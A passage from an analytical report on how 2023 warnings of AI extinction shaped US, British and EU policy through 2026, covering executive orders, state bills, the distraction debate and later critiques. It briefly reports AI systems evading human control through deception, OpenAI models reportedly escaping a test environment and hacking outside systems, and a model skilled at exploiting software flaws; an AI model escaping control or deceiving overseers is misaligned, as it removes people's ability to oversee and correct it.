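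The link is weaker in the United States. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests. Its definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception, a possibility that researchers on extinction risk had long discussed. But most of the order dealt with fraud, discrimination, privacy, jobs and other matters that the administration had worked on before the warnings. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, about eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

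Science fiction may also have helped. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who worked on the order, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is an AI, at Camp David that summer. Reed said the film gave Biden plenty more to worry about. This is only an anecdote, but Anders Sandberg had feared the opposite in 2012, when he argued that associating the subject with films would make officials dismiss it.

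Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute in a speech in London on 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley summit. She acknowledged that AI could endanger humanity's existence, then asked whether an elderly man's losing his health plan because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential for him". Her speech shows that the administration had heard the warnings but wanted the institute to have a wider purpose. The American order and the British and American institutes were created without new laws, so a later government could change them easily.

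The European Union did pass a law, the AI Act, but the European Commission had already proposed it in April 2021. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Future of Life Institute soon began lobbying for the Act to cover these models, and national governments were drafting provisions on them before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT then made these provisions a central issue in the negotiations.

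In April 2023, leading members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act responded to the pause letter. They disagreed with some of its more alarming statements but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and called for a world summit. In September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in a speech to the Parliament, Bareis and colleagues report.

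Negotiators agreed on the law in December. It requires developers of general-purpose models to provide technical documentation. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include problems of human control, according to the law's introductory text. The 2023 warnings may have strengthened these rules, but the Future of Life Institute, which grew out of the second wave of attention to AI, did more to bring them about before ChatGPT.

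It is hard to imagine any of these governments acting in 2023 without ChatGPT. Had there been no warnings about extinction, the European Union would still have passed the AI Act and the United States would probably still have issued some order, but Britain would have had much less reason to create an institute to test for catastrophic dangers. The warnings therefore seem to have affected what governments worried about more than whether they acted. Researchers who had worked on the subject for years were also available to advise officials and fill the new posts when governments began to act.

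### The charge that extinction talk is a distraction

Many people who worked on AI's existing harms disliked the new attention to extinction, arguing that it drew focus and resources away from biased software, surveillance, misinformation and lost jobs. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, had already co-written a reply to the pause letter, asking for attention to present harms instead. Bareis and colleagues add that the extinction debate tends to neglect the power of large technology companies.

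Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in its announcement that the world had to both address the immediate risks of misinformation and malicious use and prepare for worse ones. But his one-sentence statement did not mention those immediate risks, so most people who read only the statement would not have known that he held this view.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct critics' argument that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more control over the policy debate, lets companies direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not yet exist. They reply that ChatGPT explains the investment better, and that executives in other industries have usually dominated policy debates by playing down risks. They also doubt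 that a company trying to avoid regulation would tell governments its products might kill everyone.

They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported, although they accept that some measures against present harms, such as removing bias from training data, may do little to prevent extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the seven co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute. The charge may also be unsupported because nobody has collected the right evidence.

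Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the charge. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people (9,300 American and 1,500 British). One group read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophe, another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines and introductions from real news in the style of *The New York Times*. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

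Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

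This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Emma Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. The participants read five headlines once, whereas real coverage lasted for months. They could also rate every risk highly, but legislatures have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited budgets. Hoes and Gilardi did not study how either institution sets its priorities.

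The evidence on officials is mixed. Biden's order covered present harms at length, and only one of the US Senate's nine private forums on AI in late 2023 was mainly about catastrophic risks. The Bletchley summit fits the charge better, because its discussion of risks was mostly about catastrophic ones. Its organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation. Officials also heard from people with extreme views about AI risk. Connor Leahy, the head of an AI safety company, told the House of Lords that the world needed an AI "kill switch", according to Techdirt.

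In early 2024 a House of Lords committee called fears about human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article argues that the extinction debate reflects the fears of wealthy people in the global North, while misinformation was already doing damage in countries such as Kenya. News coverage gives this some support, since Allaham and colleagues found that a smaller share of articles from Africa were about existential risk than from any other region.

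Foundations continued to fund work on AI's present harms in 2023. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's previous grant to the group, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. On 1 November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's existing effects on society. These decisions may have been under way before the extinction statement, and they do not show what the same groups would have received without it.

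Donors concerned about extinction had spent far more on it. Weiss-Blatt calculates in Techdirt that effective altruist funders had given about half a billion dollars since 2014 to work on existential risk from AI, none of it to problems such as discrimination or privacy. Most of these donors cared about extinction before the 2023 coverage, so they probably would not otherwise have funded research on biased software. Government research budgets are a better place to look for displacement, but nobody seems to have compared them before and after the warnings.

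## How governments and the public received AI warnings from 2024 to 2026

In June 2023, soon after the extinction statement, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Cambridge centre warned other people worried about AI that they might have succeeded too soon. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, perhaps 20 or 30. In that case, people in 2028 would have seen many benefits from AI and some ordinary harms, such as biased software, but no catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 would look silly, and governments would be hardest to persuade just as the danger became serious.

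Readers disagreed about whether early warnings would damage later credibility. One replied that even if the danger was decades away, AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would accuse the warners of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader expected useful and apparently harmless products to make officials less willing to admit any risk. A third thought that smaller disasters, such as a suicide linked to a chatbot, would keep people uneasy.

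Ó hÉigeartaigh advised campaigners to say openly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive. He also wanted them to work with people concerned about AI's present harms, who he thought were quite likely to look right in five years. Those five years end in 2028, but governments have already turned away from the warnings once and partly returned to them.

### Had anyone cried wolf?

Early in 2025 Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who shares the fear of extinction, examined the charge that AI safety campaigners had cried wolf. Some critics say that people have always expected new technology to end the world. She found that Victorians feared trains would drive passengers mad and electric wires would kill people in the street, but no sign that they expected either to end the world. A closer case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, which a man in Hawaii sued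 to stop in 2008 because he feared it would create a black hole. Physicists explained why the collider was safe, whereas many leading AI researchers are giving the warnings themselves.

Other critics say that campaigners predicted AI disasters that never came. Hastings-Woodhouse asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of this kind that had already failed, and received none that met her standard. This was a weak search, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of her followers agreed with her.

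Hostile critics have found few failed predictions. Techdirt's *2024*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, quotes Connor Leahy's remark that he was not sure humanity would get out of this decade alive, which cannot be proved wrong before 2030. Most of its other examples are proposals for strict rules on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, had proposed banning the open release of models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Meta's Llama 2 exceeded that limit, and no disaster followed its release in 2023.

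Weiss-Blatt treats these proposals as predictions of doom. Hastings-Woodhouse replies to such complaints that someone can want a rule as a precaution without expecting a disaster if it isn't adopted. She is right, but she admits that some of the thresholds now look unworkably low and that they made the charge of crying wolf more believable. An official who had adopted one in 2023 would soon have had to explain why harmless models were illegal. Hastings-Woodhouse also thinks it will be fair to say that her own side cried wolf if AI able to disempower humanity has not appeared within about ten years.

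### Officials turn away

Between September 2024 and August 2025, officials in the United States and Britain rejected or played down much of what the 2023 warnings had encouraged.

| Date | What happened | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 | It regulated models by their size and cost, not by how risky their use was |
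| January 2025 | President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI | It burdened companies and threatened American leadership |
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance criticised AI safety at the Paris summit | Heavy regulation could kill a young industry and protect large companies from competitors |
| February 2025 | Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute | It would concentrate on crime and national security |
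| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation |
| August 2025 | David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" | No single AI model had left its competitors behind |

Officials did not give failed predictions as a main reason for dismissing AI warnings until August 2025. White House adviser David Sacks posted his remark two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, he argued that five American companies were competing closely, that open models were spreading power more widely, and that AI still could not set its own objectives. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the idea that general AI was imminent had been "effectively proven wrong".

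They had some basis for this. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the introduction to a set of MIT Technology Review interviews, reports that most interviewees expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had a year earlier. But a short delay is different from a failed prediction of extinction, and Stuart Russell told the interviewer that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence". Sacks and Krishnan were also explaining a policy the administration had adopted months before GPT-5 came out, so disappointment with that model could not have caused it. Their remarks fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's prediction, nearly three years early, but the officials were using the charge of crying wolf to defend a decision they had already made.

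Industry interests better explain the veto of SB 1047 in California. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed the bill, as did several prominent Democrats in Congress. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

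Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. Shortly before the veto, he had distinguished AI's demonstrable risks from its hypothetical ones. Weiss-Blatt sees the veto as a backlash against alarmism. Newsom may well have found a hypothetical danger easier to set aside when large employers in his state were objecting, but that would reflect a lack of evidence rather than failed predictions, since no forecast of catastrophe had yet reached its date.

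Party politics explains much of the change in Washington. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. This could have happened without any loss of faith in AI researchers. Three days later Trump signed a replacement order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the new order effectively ended the requirements for safety testing.

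Rivalry with China made the new policy easier to defend. On the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones. Three weeks later, Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In January 2026, Sacks told an audience at Davos that the United States could lose the race if states passed 1,200 different AI laws (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). Sacks was a technology investor and Vance had been one, so their concern about China is hard to separate from the industry's wish for fewer rules.

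Sacks also blamed people who warned about AI for turning Americans against it. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes Sacks's claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion on propaganda, with much of the money coming from Open Philanthropy. His evidence was that 83 percent of people surveyed in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

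The gap between China and the United States predates the alarm of 2023. When the polling company Ipsos asked a similar question in late 2021, the figures were 78 percent in China and 35 percent in the United States. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about.

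### What survived

American state governments kept making laws about catastrophic risk. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts for advice. Exactly a year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed a narrower bill, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and special liability, which companies had disliked most.

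New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Just over a week earlier, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others had launched a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act.

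Not all Republicans sided with the White House. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Platformer reports that in 2026 Trump officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon their AI safety bills. Republican-led state governments were evidently still willing to act on some of the warnings.

The renamed institutes also kept more of their original work than their new names suggest. When Britain renamed its institute, the government said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech but would still study how AI could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The American centre remained responsible for testing models for national security risks. The January 2026 hearing charter of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) lists advancing AI evaluations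 among the recommendations common to a bipartisan House group and Trump's AI plan.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, which include the provisions on systemic risk, began to apply in August 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the AI Act that cover uses such as hiring and policing.

Work on catastrophic risks survived 2025 better than work on discrimination did. Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected the people who warned of present harms to look right by 2028. The evidence suggests they still may, but governments were not rewarding them for it. The American administration's hostility to anything it considered left-wing explains this better than any advantage of the extinction argument. Officials who disliked the word "safety" could still accept the same tests if they were called security tests.

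### Mythos and the return of government review

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic let about 50 companies use a new model called Mythos. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the White House considered it a national security risk and opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies. Platformer, a newsletter whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, quotes a *New York Times* report that the administration was considering a formal government review of new models before release. Biden's order had required something similar, and Trump's officials had mocked the idea.

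Google, Microsoft and xAI soon agreed to give the government early access to their models. On 2 June, Trump signed an order on AI oversight, less than two weeks after he postponed signing a similar one (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

The model's abilities clearly triggered this change, because officials had dismissed warnings about AI for years and then changed course within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do. They also did not have to believe in superintelligence to worry that a foreign government or a criminal could use such a model to break into American computer systems. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, so the government could check the danger for itself.

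Institutions created in 2023 helped determine what the government did next. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, was to carry out the new reviews. It had made its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and more companies joined this existing arrangement in 2026. Officials also told *The New York Times* that the review could resemble one Britain was developing. Without these institutions, the government would probably have turned to its intelligence agencies, which can test software for security flaws but had less experience examining AI models for other dangers.

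It is harder to show that the earlier warnings made officials more receptive. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were very poor. The Pentagon was trying to label the company a supply-chain risk because it would not allow "all lawful use" of its models, and Sacks had described warnings about AI as a strategy for capturing regulators through fear. Officials still took Mythos seriously, which they would probably not have done if they had been ignoring everything AI companies said about danger. The cry-wolf effect was therefore weak at most, at least where the government could test the claim, which it cannot do with warnings about losing control of a future system.

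Public opinion was also pushing politicians towards caution. In polls, opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, before Mythos became a political issue. Platformer notes that the backlash was putting the administration at odds with its own voters.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to The Washington Times (2026), he said AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

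Lichtenberg (2026) shows in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that these warnings were not new. Jan Leike had said much the same about OpenAI's attitude to safety when he resigned in May 2024, and his post had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril, and about a million people saw his warning in two days. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026).

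Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon found an audience that was already angry with the AI industry. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64 percent of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about electricity prices. Gallup and YouGov each found that at least 71 percent of respondents opposed a data centre in their area. Lichtenberg also mentions availability cascades, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for beliefs that seem more plausible the more often people hear them. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right or wrong.

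Events that summer probably mattered too. Two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment, and readers in 2023 knew of no comparable incident. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

Politicians from both American parties responded within days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had favoured light regulation, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited senators to a briefing. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Some conservatives were unmoved, and The Daily Wire dismissed Coxon as a "random guy" whom television had turned into an expert overnight.

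The earlier warnings seem to have helped Coxon. Reporters checking whether a junior researcher was exaggerating could find senior people who had said similar things for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". When the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Hinton about Hubinger's figure, he called it not unreasonable. If the 2023 warnings had discredited the people who made them, producers would have had little reason to invite Hinton back.

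These politicians still had no agreed plan. Forlini complained that Coxon had left people anxious without telling them what to do, which was also a weakness of the 2023 statement. Coxon did want governments to regulate AI and slow it down, but he did not propose a bill.

### The accord of 29 September

Three weeks after Coxon's post, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

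Basu presents the accord as a response to a series of alarming safety failures at AI companies. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Coxon's post and these failures put pressure on the White House at about the same time, so it is impossible to say how much either contributed to the accord.

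The accord's terms are weak for an administration supposedly convinced that AI endangers humanity. They returned federal policy roughly to where it had been three years earlier, in July 2023, when Biden obtained voluntary promises from seven AI companies, including outside testing of their models. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". It does mention possible future laws. Republican officials who had sneered at AI safety in 2025 now had to claim that they were providing it, which makes it harder for them to dismiss the subject again. But they had not accepted the main request of those who had warned about AI, which was for binding limits on its development.

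### Does talk of extinction help AI companies?

Many critics think that extinction warnings mainly benefit the companies that issue them. The most common criticism is that the warnings are advertising. Serazio (2026) argues this in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, as does Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which suggests that a product able to destroy humanity also sounds worth enormous investment. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling" in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026).

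These critics could cite the leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned sale of shares, but it is weak evidence that the warnings are a sales technique, because American law requires a prospectus to disclose serious risks. Shortly before the accord, Reuters reported that the document set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and included a warning to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hubinger's post also seems unlikely to have been an advertisement, since he admitted that his employer did not know how to make its future product safe. Lennard (2026) reports in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI shares fell in the days after Coxon's warning.

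Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about AI's abilities, accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon and his colleagues are sincere, but he objects to the effect of their warnings. He argues that ten years of such talk has made AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in more money each time. He gives no figures to support this. Early warnings did help to create some of these companies, but their later investors could see working products and paying customers.

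In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who kept saying general AI was close persuaded American officials that the country's survival depended on it. When Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human control, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to OpenAI instead. Marcus only suggests that the hype was part of Hegseth's motive, and armed forces want useful technology anyway. The argument is still plausible, because a warning that AI will be overwhelmingly powerful gives a government a reason to own it as well as to control it. Marcus also fears that false alarms will lead people to ignore warnings when true general AI arrives, a concern similar to Ó hÉigeartaigh's in 2023.

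Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, take long-term risks seriously but argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that extinction is a convenient danger for a company to discuss. They reason that the company keeps its profits if AI remains under control, and that profits no longer matter if AI kills everyone, so the danger costs the company nothing in the near term, unlike a rule about discrimination or energy use. They add that multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live makes every present injustice look unimportant.

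This argument is persuasive about the danger, but much less so about laws to prevent it. SB 1047 would have made companies pay for audits and exposed them to lawsuits, and most of the large companies opposed it. The accord of September 2026 fits the argument better, because the companies received public credit for addressing a threat to humanity in return for agreeing to checks they largely run themselves.

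Loi and colleagues also show how donors gained access to politicians. Open Philanthropy paid for a fellowship that placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's AI forums. But most of those forums dealt with other subjects, so access did not give the donors control of the agenda.

Other critics are more concerned with who counts as an expert. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because they assumed that people who build AI must know best. Ball has a good point, since knowing how to train a model does not make someone an authority on wars, governments or the ways a species might die out. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, an interview presented by Shermer (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker also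 questions where precise-sounding estimates of extinction come from. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases, and so is an estimate close to zero.

Lennard argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid known harms, and finds it suspicious that company heads called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and classroom AI was growing. If the call was meant to distract people, it did not work very well. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both moved to pause or restrict data centres that summer, and anger about data centres probably helped Coxon's warning spread.

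### Is a long delay still likely?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's scenario depended on dangerous AI still being more than ten years away in 2023. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that people in the field long expected general AI to take many decades, but most estimates now range from a few years to 20 years. That range is still consistent with his long delay, but she gave it before Mythos appeared. By September 2026, Axios was reporting that AI had improved enormously within a year at working independently, hacking and speeding up AI research.

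If progress continues at this pace, few people in 2028 will think that those who warned about AI in 2023 exaggerated what it could do. One reader told Ó hÉigeartaigh that impressive progress would protect their reputation, while another reader expected people to stop worrying. The second described 2025 quite well, but the first looks closer to right.

The pace could still slow, and in 2025 many safety researchers were moving their own estimates later. Very capable AI might also arrive and do no catastrophic harm, either because precautions worked or because the danger was smaller than Hinton and others believe, and officials could find it hard to tell which.

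Some of the recent warnings are also easier to disprove than those of 2023. The extinction statement gave no date, but Coxon spoke of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years. Even by Hubinger's estimate, humanity is much more likely than not to survive that long. If nothing terrible has happened by 2030, many people will remember the date and forget that Coxon only said AI *could* kill everyone by then.
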